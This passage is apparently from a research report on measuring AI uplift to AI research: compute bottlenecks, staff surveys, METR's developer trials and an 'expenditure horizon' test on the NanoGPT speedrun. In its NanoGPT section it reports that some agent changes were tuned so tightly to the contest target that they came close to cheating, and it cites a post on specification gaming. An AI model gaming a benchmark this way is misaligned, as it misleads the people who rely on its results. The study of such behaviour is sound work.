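With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can never rise above 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2 times its original level. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, doubling aggregate progress takes an algorithmic multiplier of 2.5. Even an infinite labor acceleration would therefore not be enough unless the developer also got more compute than it would have had without AI. The dispute is hard to settle from experience because the three assumptions in the table give nearly the same research effort when staff are twice as fast, and diverge widely only at speedups that nobody has observed.

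Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies spent their money. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and labor are substitutes, companies should buy so much more compute that wages become a smaller share of the research budget. If they are complements, wages should become a larger share, because extra chips are of little use without people.

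Whitfill and Wu found that when the price of compute fell by 1% relative to wages, companies' research compute per employee rose by about 2.6% (an elasticity of 2.58). That would make compute and labor good substitutes and the bottleneck weak.

But this calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. Models have grown enormously, and if researchers need to test ideas at close to full scale, each test now takes far more compute than it used to. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Although compute got cheaper, these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as they would on something they can't do without. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically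 indistinguishable from zero, and a true value of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The second version has some support. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, yet it changed the result completely. But the second version depends heavily on the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though the two figures may rest on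 different definitions of research and training. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but the estimate could be badly distorted if the true ratio changed over time.

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that labor can make experiments more informative. Researchers with more time can choose ideas more carefully, design better tests and try things out at a small scale first. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this in their second version. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size of a frontier model, they can run a thousand times as many as they could at full size. They keep the factor constant, which assumes that AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments. If AI researchers could learn as much from experiments half as large, the same chips would support twice as many useful experiments,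 so better labor would relieve the shortage of compute.

Whether AI can do this is an empirical question that can't be answered with spending data from before 2025. Whitfill and Wu assume that essentially all research labor in those years was human and treat it as uniform in quality. The data might show how companies trade off more people against more chips, but they don't cover researchers much faster or more perceptive than the ones the companies already had.

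Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. Two team members wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that the least certain relationship in their model is how much the rate of algorithmic progress rises as AI becomes more capable. They listed data, training compute, the compute that runs AI researchers, and experiments as possible bottlenecks, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

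AI companies could reduce the uncertainty themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and measuring how much progress each team makes. They concede that this would be expensive, but a company could save money by varying the amount of AI labor instead of human labor. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. A manager who expects 1.3 times the progress from twice the researchers implies a labor exponent of about 0.38 for headcount. But the survey would also have to ask about much larger changes to distinguish whether labor and compute are complements or substitutes, because these possibilities look so similar at a doubling.

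### How fast would researchers have to work?

Published estimates of how much research labor must speed up to double the pace of AI progress range from about 3.5 times to perhaps 40 times. Kwa's estimate of 3.5 is the lowest because it covers only algorithmic progress. Greenblatt uses nearly the same assumptions and estimates 5.3 for aggregate progress.

Greenblatt also reports that, as he understands it, the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, would require about 8. He describes his own formula as a simplified version of that model with somewhat different constants. The gap between his 5.3 and their 8 need not reflect a deep disagreement, since lowering the algorithmic fraction of progress from two thirds to a half raises his figure to 7.4. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) builds on earlier models that split research into many tasks.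 Those earlier models take as inputs the share of tasks that AI can do and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers. A labor share can therefore help predict a speedup, but only with assumptions about how tasks and compute combine.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview estimates that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". In a survey, Anthropic staff had reported a productivity gain of about fourfold. If that means a serial labor acceleration of 4, doubling progress would take an acceleration of about 40.

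Greenblatt is very skeptical of this estimate. By his formula, staff who worked 40 times as fast would raise algorithmic progress 7.6-fold and aggregate progress more than fivefold. But the estimate isn't impossible. If algorithms supply half of progress, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, and the labor exponent is 0.3, staff would have to work 39 times as fast to double aggregate progress. Strong complementarity between labor and compute could raise that number further. Anthropic would then be assuming a much tighter compute bottleneck than Greenblatt or the AI Futures Project does.

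| Estimate | Labor acceleration needed | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | Exponent of 0.55; doubles algorithmic progress only |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 | Exponent of 0.55; algorithms supply two thirds of aggregate progress |
| AI Futures Project | About 8 | Greenblatt's understanding of the group's model |
| Anthropic | About 40, if the surveyed gain is a serial labor acceleration | Ten times the observed uplift |

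The number 40 may also rest on a misunderstanding. Greenblatt suggests that the survey could mostly reflect how impressed the staff were. If so, a tenfold higher answer has no clear meaning in terms of labor. His own guess for the serial labor acceleration at the time was about 1.55. Ten times that is 15.5, which corresponds to an exponent of about a third if algorithms supply two thirds of progress. This exponent is still a pessimistic estimate of what faster researchers can achieve, but it is within the range Greenblatt considers plausible.

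The choice affects how close a developer believes it is to the threshold. A company whose researchers actually worked four times as fast would be past Kwa's figure, three quarters of the way to Greenblatt's, and a tenth of the way to 40. Kwa noted in July 2026 that Anthropic had not published the method behind its claim that its overall speedup was well short of a doubling, so outsiders could not check which assumptions led to that estimate.

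## Surveys: how much staff say AI speeds them up

To use these formulas, a developer has to estimate how much faster AI makes its staff, and the easiest way is to ask them. The AI Futures Project, Anthropic and METR have all run such surveys. The results range from 1.15 to 4, but the respondents weren't all estimating the same thing.

| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
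| Late 2024 | 4 researchers at leading AI companies | Speedup of their company's algorithmic progress | Median about 1.15× |
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | How much more they got done | About 1.5× |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | Productivity gain with Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic staff | Output in the past week with Mythos Preview | About 4× |
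| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of their work, and speed at their tasks | Value 1.4–2×, speed 3× |

### Asking for the multiplier itself

Only the AI Futures Project asked for a progress multiplier. While preparing the AI 2027 scenario, it asked four researchers how much AI assistance was speeding up algorithmic progress at their companies, compared with having no AI systems from after 2022. The median answer was about 1.15. A fifth researcher later said the speedup was already twofold, but the forecasters doubted this.

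The forecasters thought even 1.15 was probably too high, because researchers tend to underestimate how much smaller the speedup in progress is than the speedup in labor. Other answers in the survey suggested that at least two respondents had confused the two. By Greenblatt's formula, staff who were 15% faster would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 8%. The scenario used 5% for December 2024, although its baseline allowed slightly newer AI systems.

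### Anthropic's staff and its chief executive

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their own productivity. They reported getting about 50% more done with AI. They also said that they used Claude for about 60% of their work, and that 27% of the work it helped with would not have been done otherwise. Roughly a sixth of all their work was therefore extra, and counting it at full value exaggerates the gain.

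In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 staff how much Claude Opus 4.6 increased their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (twice as productive) and a mean of 152%. The sample was so small that leaving out the 700% answer would lower the mean to about 115%. Anthropic noted that the results were more modest than those of its earlier surveys, which had focused on "superusers".

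That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were giving a total speedup of maybe 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. His estimate and the twofold median can both be right, although they sound inconsistent.

One reason is that progress also depends on compute. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the speed of staff raises aggregate progress by about 31%. If the exponent for labor is 0.3, the lowest value he considers plausible, the gain is about 15%, which is within Amodei's range.

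Another reason is that a company can speed up less than its typical employee. If engineers write code twice as fast but reviewers read it no faster, the finished code waits for review. Anthropic has since reported this problem with human code review.

The 16 staff may also have overestimated how much AI speeds them up. With Greenblatt's preferred exponent, a 15–20% speedup requires people to work only about 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast. Amodei didn't specify whether he meant aggregate progress or just the company's own output, so we can't use his estimate to tell which explanation is right.

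### The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff gave their much higher estimate for Mythos Preview only a month later. Anthropic first reported the number without the survey question. Greenblatt complained in his Redwood Research post that readers couldn't tell what the number meant or how much Anthropic believed it. If the fourfold figure were a true serial labor acceleration, he would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4.

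Anthropic then published the wording in its *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026). The figure came from an informal poll on Slack, a workplace chat service. The 130 people who chose to answer estimated how many times as much they had produced in the past week as they would have without any AI model, counting only core projects that their teams would have pursued anyway. The options were 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, and 20 or more.

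The geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does, was about 4. Anthropic's June essay also gives the median as about 4. Since 4 wasn't an option, the median can be exactly 4 only if half the staff chose 3 or less and the other half chose 5 or more.

This is a fairly good poll question because it specifies a baseline and tries to exclude extra work. But Anthropic told people that a quick guess was fine, and it is hard to guess quickly how last week would have gone without tools you now use all day. Anthropic also pointed out that many staff had moved to different kinds of work since the models were weaker. Those staff had no recent experience of doing their current work without AI.

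The sample and the answer options probably pushed the result upward. Staff who hadn't used the model meaningfully were told to skip the poll, and those most impressed by it may have been the most eager to reply. Nobody could report a slowdown, because the lowest option was no change. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude at Work Survey* did have an option for people who got less done than before. That option matters because people in an early 2025 METR trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points on average.

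Anthropic has become more cautious about the number. At first it said that it took the result seriously and that the figure matched its own experience. In the Opus 4.7 card, it said it was highly uncertain about the figure and suggested that the poll was more useful for tracking changes over time. By June, it expected that the true uplift had been "somewhat lower", but still found it plausible that many technical staff did their core work several times faster.

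Greenblatt's own guess for the serial labor acceleration is 1.55, though he has low confidence in it. He puts research engineering alone at 1.75. He thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question carefully would put the overall figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. By his formula, an acceleration of 1.55 would speed up aggregate progress by about 18%, while a fourfold acceleration would speed it up by 75%, which is close to Anthropic's threshold.

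### Speed and value

To find out how much the wording matters, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much faster AI made them at their tasks, and separately how much more valuable their work was as a result. The median reported speedup was threefold. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on how METR phrased the question.

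METR had expected speed to come out higher, because extra work inflates it. Suppose an academic spends nine tenths of the week on ordinary work and the rest building a website with AI. If the site would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the week's output would have taken

0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks

without AI. The academic can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9, even if the site is hardly worth having. A question about value avoids this trap, though people find it harder to answer. METR was actually surprised that the gap between the two measures wasn't larger.

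The value questions came in several versions. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. They also estimated what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI in the same time. METR intended this fraction to be roughly the reciprocal of the answer in months, so that someone who would have needed two months would answer a half, but the answers differed noticeably from this. METR had also expected people to name more copies than months, because dividing work among several people involves some loss, but the data didn't clearly show this. Respondents seem to have relied on a general impression of how much AI helps and converted it imprecisely into the units of each question.

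Answering the same question for each year, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. This is better evidence of a rising trend than a comparison between Anthropic's surveys, which used different questions and different people. But respondents estimated the 2025 gain from memory a year later, and may have remembered it as smaller partly because they knew the tools had improved.

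METR also tried to check the most extreme answers, which came from seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they learned from the earlier trial to distrust their impressions, but they may also have overcorrected or had work that AI helps with less.

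The sample is another reason for caution. METR found respondents through the code-sharing site GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. More than a third of respondents were academics or PhD students. Their experience may differ from that of researchers at a company like Anthropic, who have better access to new models but also depend more on large experiments.

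### Survey answers as safety evidence

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to assess a model's risk. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, using a survey of 16 employees as its main evidence. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The model had already passed most of Anthropic's formal tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer rule out the risk.

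The survey also couldn't rule out replacement, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought replacement had a 1% chance would have given the same answer as someone who thought it had a 49% chance. That difference is crucial to a claim of very low risk.

The framing also hinted at the answer Anthropic expected. Anthropic told staff in the opening line that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. It put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

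Five of the 16 nevertheless chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to ask what they had meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to Anthropic, the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But because Anthropic followed up only with people who gave worrying answers, it could correct only overestimates of the model.

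One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. The correct count was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who didn't answer. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood in April and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the count, as METR expected.

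The larger problem is that the question was about replacing people, and correcting the count would not fix that. METR pointed out that AI could take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans still chose the direction of research. Progress might then accelerate enormously, even though every respondent could truthfully say that the model was not a substitute for a researcher. METR did agree that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based that judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

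Anthropic repeated the survey for Mythos Preview with 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it about an even chance or better of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it didn't, which removed one source of bias. The lowest answer staff could choose was still a chance below 50%, though, and Anthropic had asked each person to spend only ten minutes on the survey.

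About two thirds of the 18 also said Mythos Preview could already handle a day-long task on its own, including resolving the ambiguity they would leave to a junior colleague. So a model can do much of a junior researcher's work, and presumably speed up the people around it, even when most staff still don't see it as a replacement.

### Proposals for better surveys

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and put the question to managers or people who study productivity, who may judge an employee's output more soberly than the employee does. For questions about risk, METR proposes using neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding an option for chances below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also wants companies to report what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

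METR would also like to survey the same people again. It could then ask someone who predicted a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027 what the gain turned out to be. This would show whether forecasts match later impressions, but those impressions could still be wrong.

METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, since the choice was hypothetical and most of the benefit of an employee's productivity goes to the employer. As a stricter check, it suggests taking the tools away from some people for a month, so that their stated price has consequences, and asking employers how much money they would accept for the loss.

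In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt says he would rather hear from employees who understand the different notions of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting than from a representative sample. This should reduce confusion between labor speed and progress, but it protects less against bias, since people with strong views about AI's future may be overrepresented. He would also like company leaders to give and explain their own estimates of serial labor acceleration. Ideally, an outside organization would run the same survey at every company.

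A reader of the Redwood Research post suggested that Greenblatt's organization or the AI Futures Project could draft the questions, in case companies weren't asking because they didn't know what to ask. Another reader saw a problem with defining the speedup as serial labor acceleration. Even people who worked several times faster without AI would write less code than people with AI do now, because writing it by hand would still take more effort, and they would use the extra speed for other things. Respondents therefore have to judge whether two different sets of work are equally valuable, which is hard to do in a quick poll.

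A company would still have to work out its progress multiplier even if every employee answered accurately. METR notes that individual gains leave out changes in how the company is organized and any research AI systems do on their own. Leaving out the AI systems' own research will matter more as agents need less supervision, because employees' estimates of their own productivity will then include less of what the agents contribute.

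## Experiments: people with and without AI, and AI agents against people

People surveyed about AI's effect on their work have to guess how the work would have gone without it. An experiment can replace that guess with a measurement. If it randomly selects the tasks on which people may use AI, the tasks in the two groups should be about equally hard on average, so a clear difference in how long they take is probably due to the AI. Such an experiment comes closer than any other kind of evidence to observing the counterfactual baseline, but it does so for single tasks rather than for a company's progress.

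### METR's first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial for METR using the AI tools of February to June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contribute to open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

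The developers described each task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, which AI can increase even when no more work gets done. Others had used invented tasks. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, AI sped programmers up by 56% at writing a very basic web server, but AI models have probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

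The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In terms of speed, AI made them about 0.84 times as fast, while they believed it had made them 1.25 times as fast. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction in time and machine learning researchers 38%.

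The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are so old. Even at the time, Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general. They examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, and many of the factors they identified were specific to experts working on mature projects they knew well. The sample of 16 people was also small. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. Its estimates ranged from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to almost three times as long.

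The developers' misjudgment is harder to dismiss. Even if AI had slowed them by only 2%, the low end of the confidence interval, their belief that it had saved them 20% of their time would be off by 22 percentage points.

### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Across more than 800 tasks, the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures mean the two groups worked about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, but both intervals include a slowdown.

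When METR (2026) published these numbers in February, it called them an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. Programmers had started handing whole tasks to agents such as Claude Code, and a growing share of them didn't want to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

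A few missing tasks of that kind can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, AI appears to make no difference.

Randomizing the included tasks couldn't fix this, and it created another problem because some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were assigned to do it without AI. One finished none of those tasks. Agents also made time harder to record, because people often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI, but it thinks the main cause was that they expected more from AI.

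METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound, but no one knows how far below the true speedup they are. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then estimated a speedup of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a large effect, but the adjustment can't account for tasks unlike any in the sample, which may well include tasks that AI shortens from 20 hours to two.

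Taken at face value, the returning developers' speedup of 1.22 would mean very little for a progress threshold. By Greenblatt's formula, if algorithms supply two thirds of progress, staff who sped up that much would raise aggregate progress by about 8%. Doubling aggregate progress would take a labor acceleration of about 5.3, meaning that tasks done with AI would take about a fifth of the time. An effect that large would show up clearly in a small trial. But hardly any volunteers would agree to do half their work without AI, at a fifth of the speed, so such a trial becomes harder to run as an AI developer gets closer to the threshold.

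### What a trial of single tasks leaves out

Even with full cooperation, a trial of single tasks would miss much of what determines the progress multiplier. For example, AI changes which tasks people choose. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value, and notes that the three can differ a lot. For the translator in the first section, a trial would show a speedup of 2 on the tasks she did before she had the program and 4 on her current tasks, which include the letters, though the gain in value is close to 2.

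A second difficulty is that researchers at an AI company compete for the same chips. Suppose two equal teams share a cluster, and AI makes one of them four times as fast. That team has more ideas to test, so it gets two thirds of the experiment compute. By Greenblatt's formula, its research effort is 4<sup>0.55</sup> × 2<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 2.9 times the other team's. If the whole company had AI, no team could take chips from a slower one, and research effort would rise only about 2.1-fold. The trial would exaggerate the gain unless each team had a fixed compute budget.

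Colleagues affect each other in other ways too. If the team with AI builds a better debugging tool and everyone adopts it, the team without AI speeds up as well, and the measured difference shrinks. If the team without AI has to review the other team's code, it slows down and the difference grows. Comparing the two groups can't reveal either effect, because both groups have changed.

There is good evidence that productivity gains on individual tasks only partly carry through to a company's output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million work events at 718 firms, and differences in when those firms adopted AI coding tools, to estimate the tools' effects. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry through to the firms' software output. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took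 longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A randomized trial that measured time only until the programmer submitted the code would miss this extra work. METR's 2025 trial did include the developers' own time after review, but not the reviewers' time. AI companies may lose less of the gain than these firms did if they can trust AI to do the reviewing, or more if their experiments also have to wait for compute.

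### Trials inside a laboratory

An AI company can avoid the main problem with METR's follow-up by assigning its own staff to work without AI instead of looking for volunteers. Chan and colleagues include randomized comparisons of people and AI among the measures they propose for AI companies, though they warn that these take much more effort than staff surveys. They add that a company could use the results to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research.

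The simplest design would withhold AI from each researcher in randomly chosen weeks. Everyone then serves as their own comparison, so the company needs fewer people. But researchers can put off tasks that suit AI until a week when they have it, and an experiment that an agent sets up in one week may deliver its results in a week without AI. Withholding AI from whole teams for a few months would reduce both problems. It would also capture some of how teammates help or delay each other. But a company has a limited number of teams, and they progress at different speeds anyway, so chance differences between them could easily hide a real effect.

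Someone would also have to score the teams' work, since every team works for the same three months and they can't be compared by hours spent. The company could give all the teams the same training problem and measure how much less compute their methods need, but it would then be paying them to duplicate each other's work.

To estimate the cost, suppose a company keeps AI from 50 researchers for four weeks. If AI normally makes them 1.5 times as productive, they lose a third of their usual output, or about 67 person-weeks. If it makes them four times as productive, they lose 150 person-weeks. At a salary of $300,000 a year, which METR considers a reasonable starting figure for a junior AI researcher, the loss is around $400,000 or $900,000. The true cost is probably higher, because researchers at a leading company are worth more to it than their salaries, and the delay matters more if competitors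 are close behind. Since the cost rises with the speedup being measured, a company that finds the trial too expensive already has some evidence that the speedup is large.

Another option is to let everyone use AI but give some people an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, compared Anthropic's Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.6 in this way. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives a model additional training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

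People object much less to using an older model than to using none, and because everyone worked on the same task, nobody could hold back the work that suited AI best. But the 1.8 is an uplift over Opus 4.6. To get the uplift over no AI, METR would have to multiply it by the uplift from Opus 4.6 over unaided work on the same task. If that were 1.5, the total would be 2.7, and if it were 3, the total would be 5.4. A chain of such comparisons could show how quickly uplift is growing from one model to the next, but the first comparison would still need a baseline without AI, and errors would multiply along the chain. The figure also counts only active human hours, so it leaves out any difference in how long the agents ran or how much compute they used.

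*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, suggests a cheaper approach: estimate how long a set of tasks would take a person without AI, then pay people to do them with the latest model. Testing each new model on fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost about $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in AI research. At that price, a company could test every release. The time without AI is still an estimate, as in a survey, but it can be made carefully and in advance. Occasionally paying someone to do a task without AI would show how accurate the estimates are.

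None of these designs can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic's threshold can depend on expected progress. In March 2026, METR researchers tried a tabletop exercise in which they planned their work as if they had agents that could complete well-defined tasks that take people 200 hours, with a 50% success rate. Under the rules, a gamemaster decided how well the agents did on tasks whose results are harder to check (METR, 2026). An exercise like this can reveal bottlenecks that people hadn't thought of, but the resulting speedup estimate depends on what the gamemaster believes.

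### The expenditure horizon

Testing an agent that works alone doesn't require anyone to give up AI for the comparison. Researchers can give the agent a problem and ask what the same improvement would have cost with human labor. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure based on this idea, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would improve a solution by the same amount. The agent does better than the person on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

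The measure assumes that agents start well but run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR explains this pattern with a model that compares finding improvements to picking apples. If agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, they find those quickly and cheaply, leaving little for a second agent working on the same problem. Running a good agent twice therefore won't necessarily double a company's gains.

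METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The best time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026, over 82 records. The contest is a reasonable stand-in for research on training methods, and one of its inventions, the Muon optimizer, is now widely used. However, the model in the contest is far smaller than anything a leading company would train.

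METR had already classified the records by how original they were. Contributors set the early records mostly by importing or adapting known techniques, while later ones increasingly relied on inventions. An original change took roughly eight times as much effort for each 1% gain as an imported one, so METR based its estimate of human effort on the records since January 2025, when fewer easy imports remained.

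Two prolific contributors told METR that six of their records, a combined improvement of 9.8%, had taken them about 142 hours, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. It estimated about 10 hours for each 1%, but it had underestimated the two contributors' hours, and correcting for this raised the figure to about 16. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. This cost barely changed as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, though one would expect improvements to get more expensive as good ideas run out.

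The estimate is rough and probably too low. METR left out another 500 hours or so that one contributor had spent over the year thinking about and discussing the contest. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours come to about 28 per record, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average.

### Six agents on NanoGPT

METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on AI use and chips. Running times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will find some that only look like improvements. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. All the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, which gave them horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300.

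Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%. Gains of that size match the improvement from one or two typical human records. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labor would have made training about 4% faster.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and as less useful for other models than the changes people tend to make. Some of the rejected changes were tuned so tightly to the contest's target that they came close to cheating.

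The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in that assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. It also changes which model ranks higher, but only in the top row. The gain in training speed is more robust, because the agents found about 1% to 1.5% regardless of the cost of human labor.

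Other features of the test could have hurt or helped the agents' results. METR included chips in the agents' costs, where they made up 70% to 90% of the total for most runs, but ignored the contributors' spending on chips because it was small. METR thinks its setup wasted compute, but that fixing this wouldn't change the horizons or the maximum gains much. The starting record already included some improvements found by AI, so some of the easy improvements had already been made. On the other hand, METR couldn't rule out that the companies had trained their models on this contest. When it started agents from a much older record, Opus 4.7 applied later improvements it had memorized, so METR didn't count those runs as evidence.

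One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". This doesn't settle the dispute about compute bottlenecks, because a full NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, while testing an idea at full scale at a leading company can cost millions of dollars.

The results are also dated. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest with an image classifier, in which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while Anthropic's newer Fable introduced new ideas. METR (2026) judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it performed strongly on a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun. If agents keep finding improvements more cheaply than people at any budget, the two cost curves will never cross and the horizon will be undefined,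 but by then agents would have automated research of this kind.

Timed contests probably show agents at their best, though. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent could have a very long time horizon on NanoGPT and still help little in deciding what to research.

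The expenditure horizon compares agents working alone with people working alone, but AI companies mostly have people working with agents. This is the measure's biggest gap, because agents with a low horizon could still speed people up a lot if they took over the part of the job that takes most of the time. The two contributors' accounts suggest how much the speedup could vary. For one record, about 20 of the 25 hours went into finding the idea and most of the rest into tuning, so an agent that did all the tuning would have made the contributor only about 1.25 times as fast. Another record took 16 hours, nearly all of them spent tuning, so an agent good at tuning might have done almost all the work. METR would like to measure the speedup directly by comparing people with and without AI on the same problem, but says that such an experiment is difficult to organize.

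## Work records: what code output and session transcripts imply

An AI company can study how people work with agents without running an experiment, because its code repositories keep every change staff make and its coding agents save transcripts of their sessions. These records cover real work, and nobody has to give up AI to produce them. But they only show work done with AI, so to estimate a speedup, the company has to compare that work with earlier work or guess how long it would have taken without AI.

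### Eight times as much code

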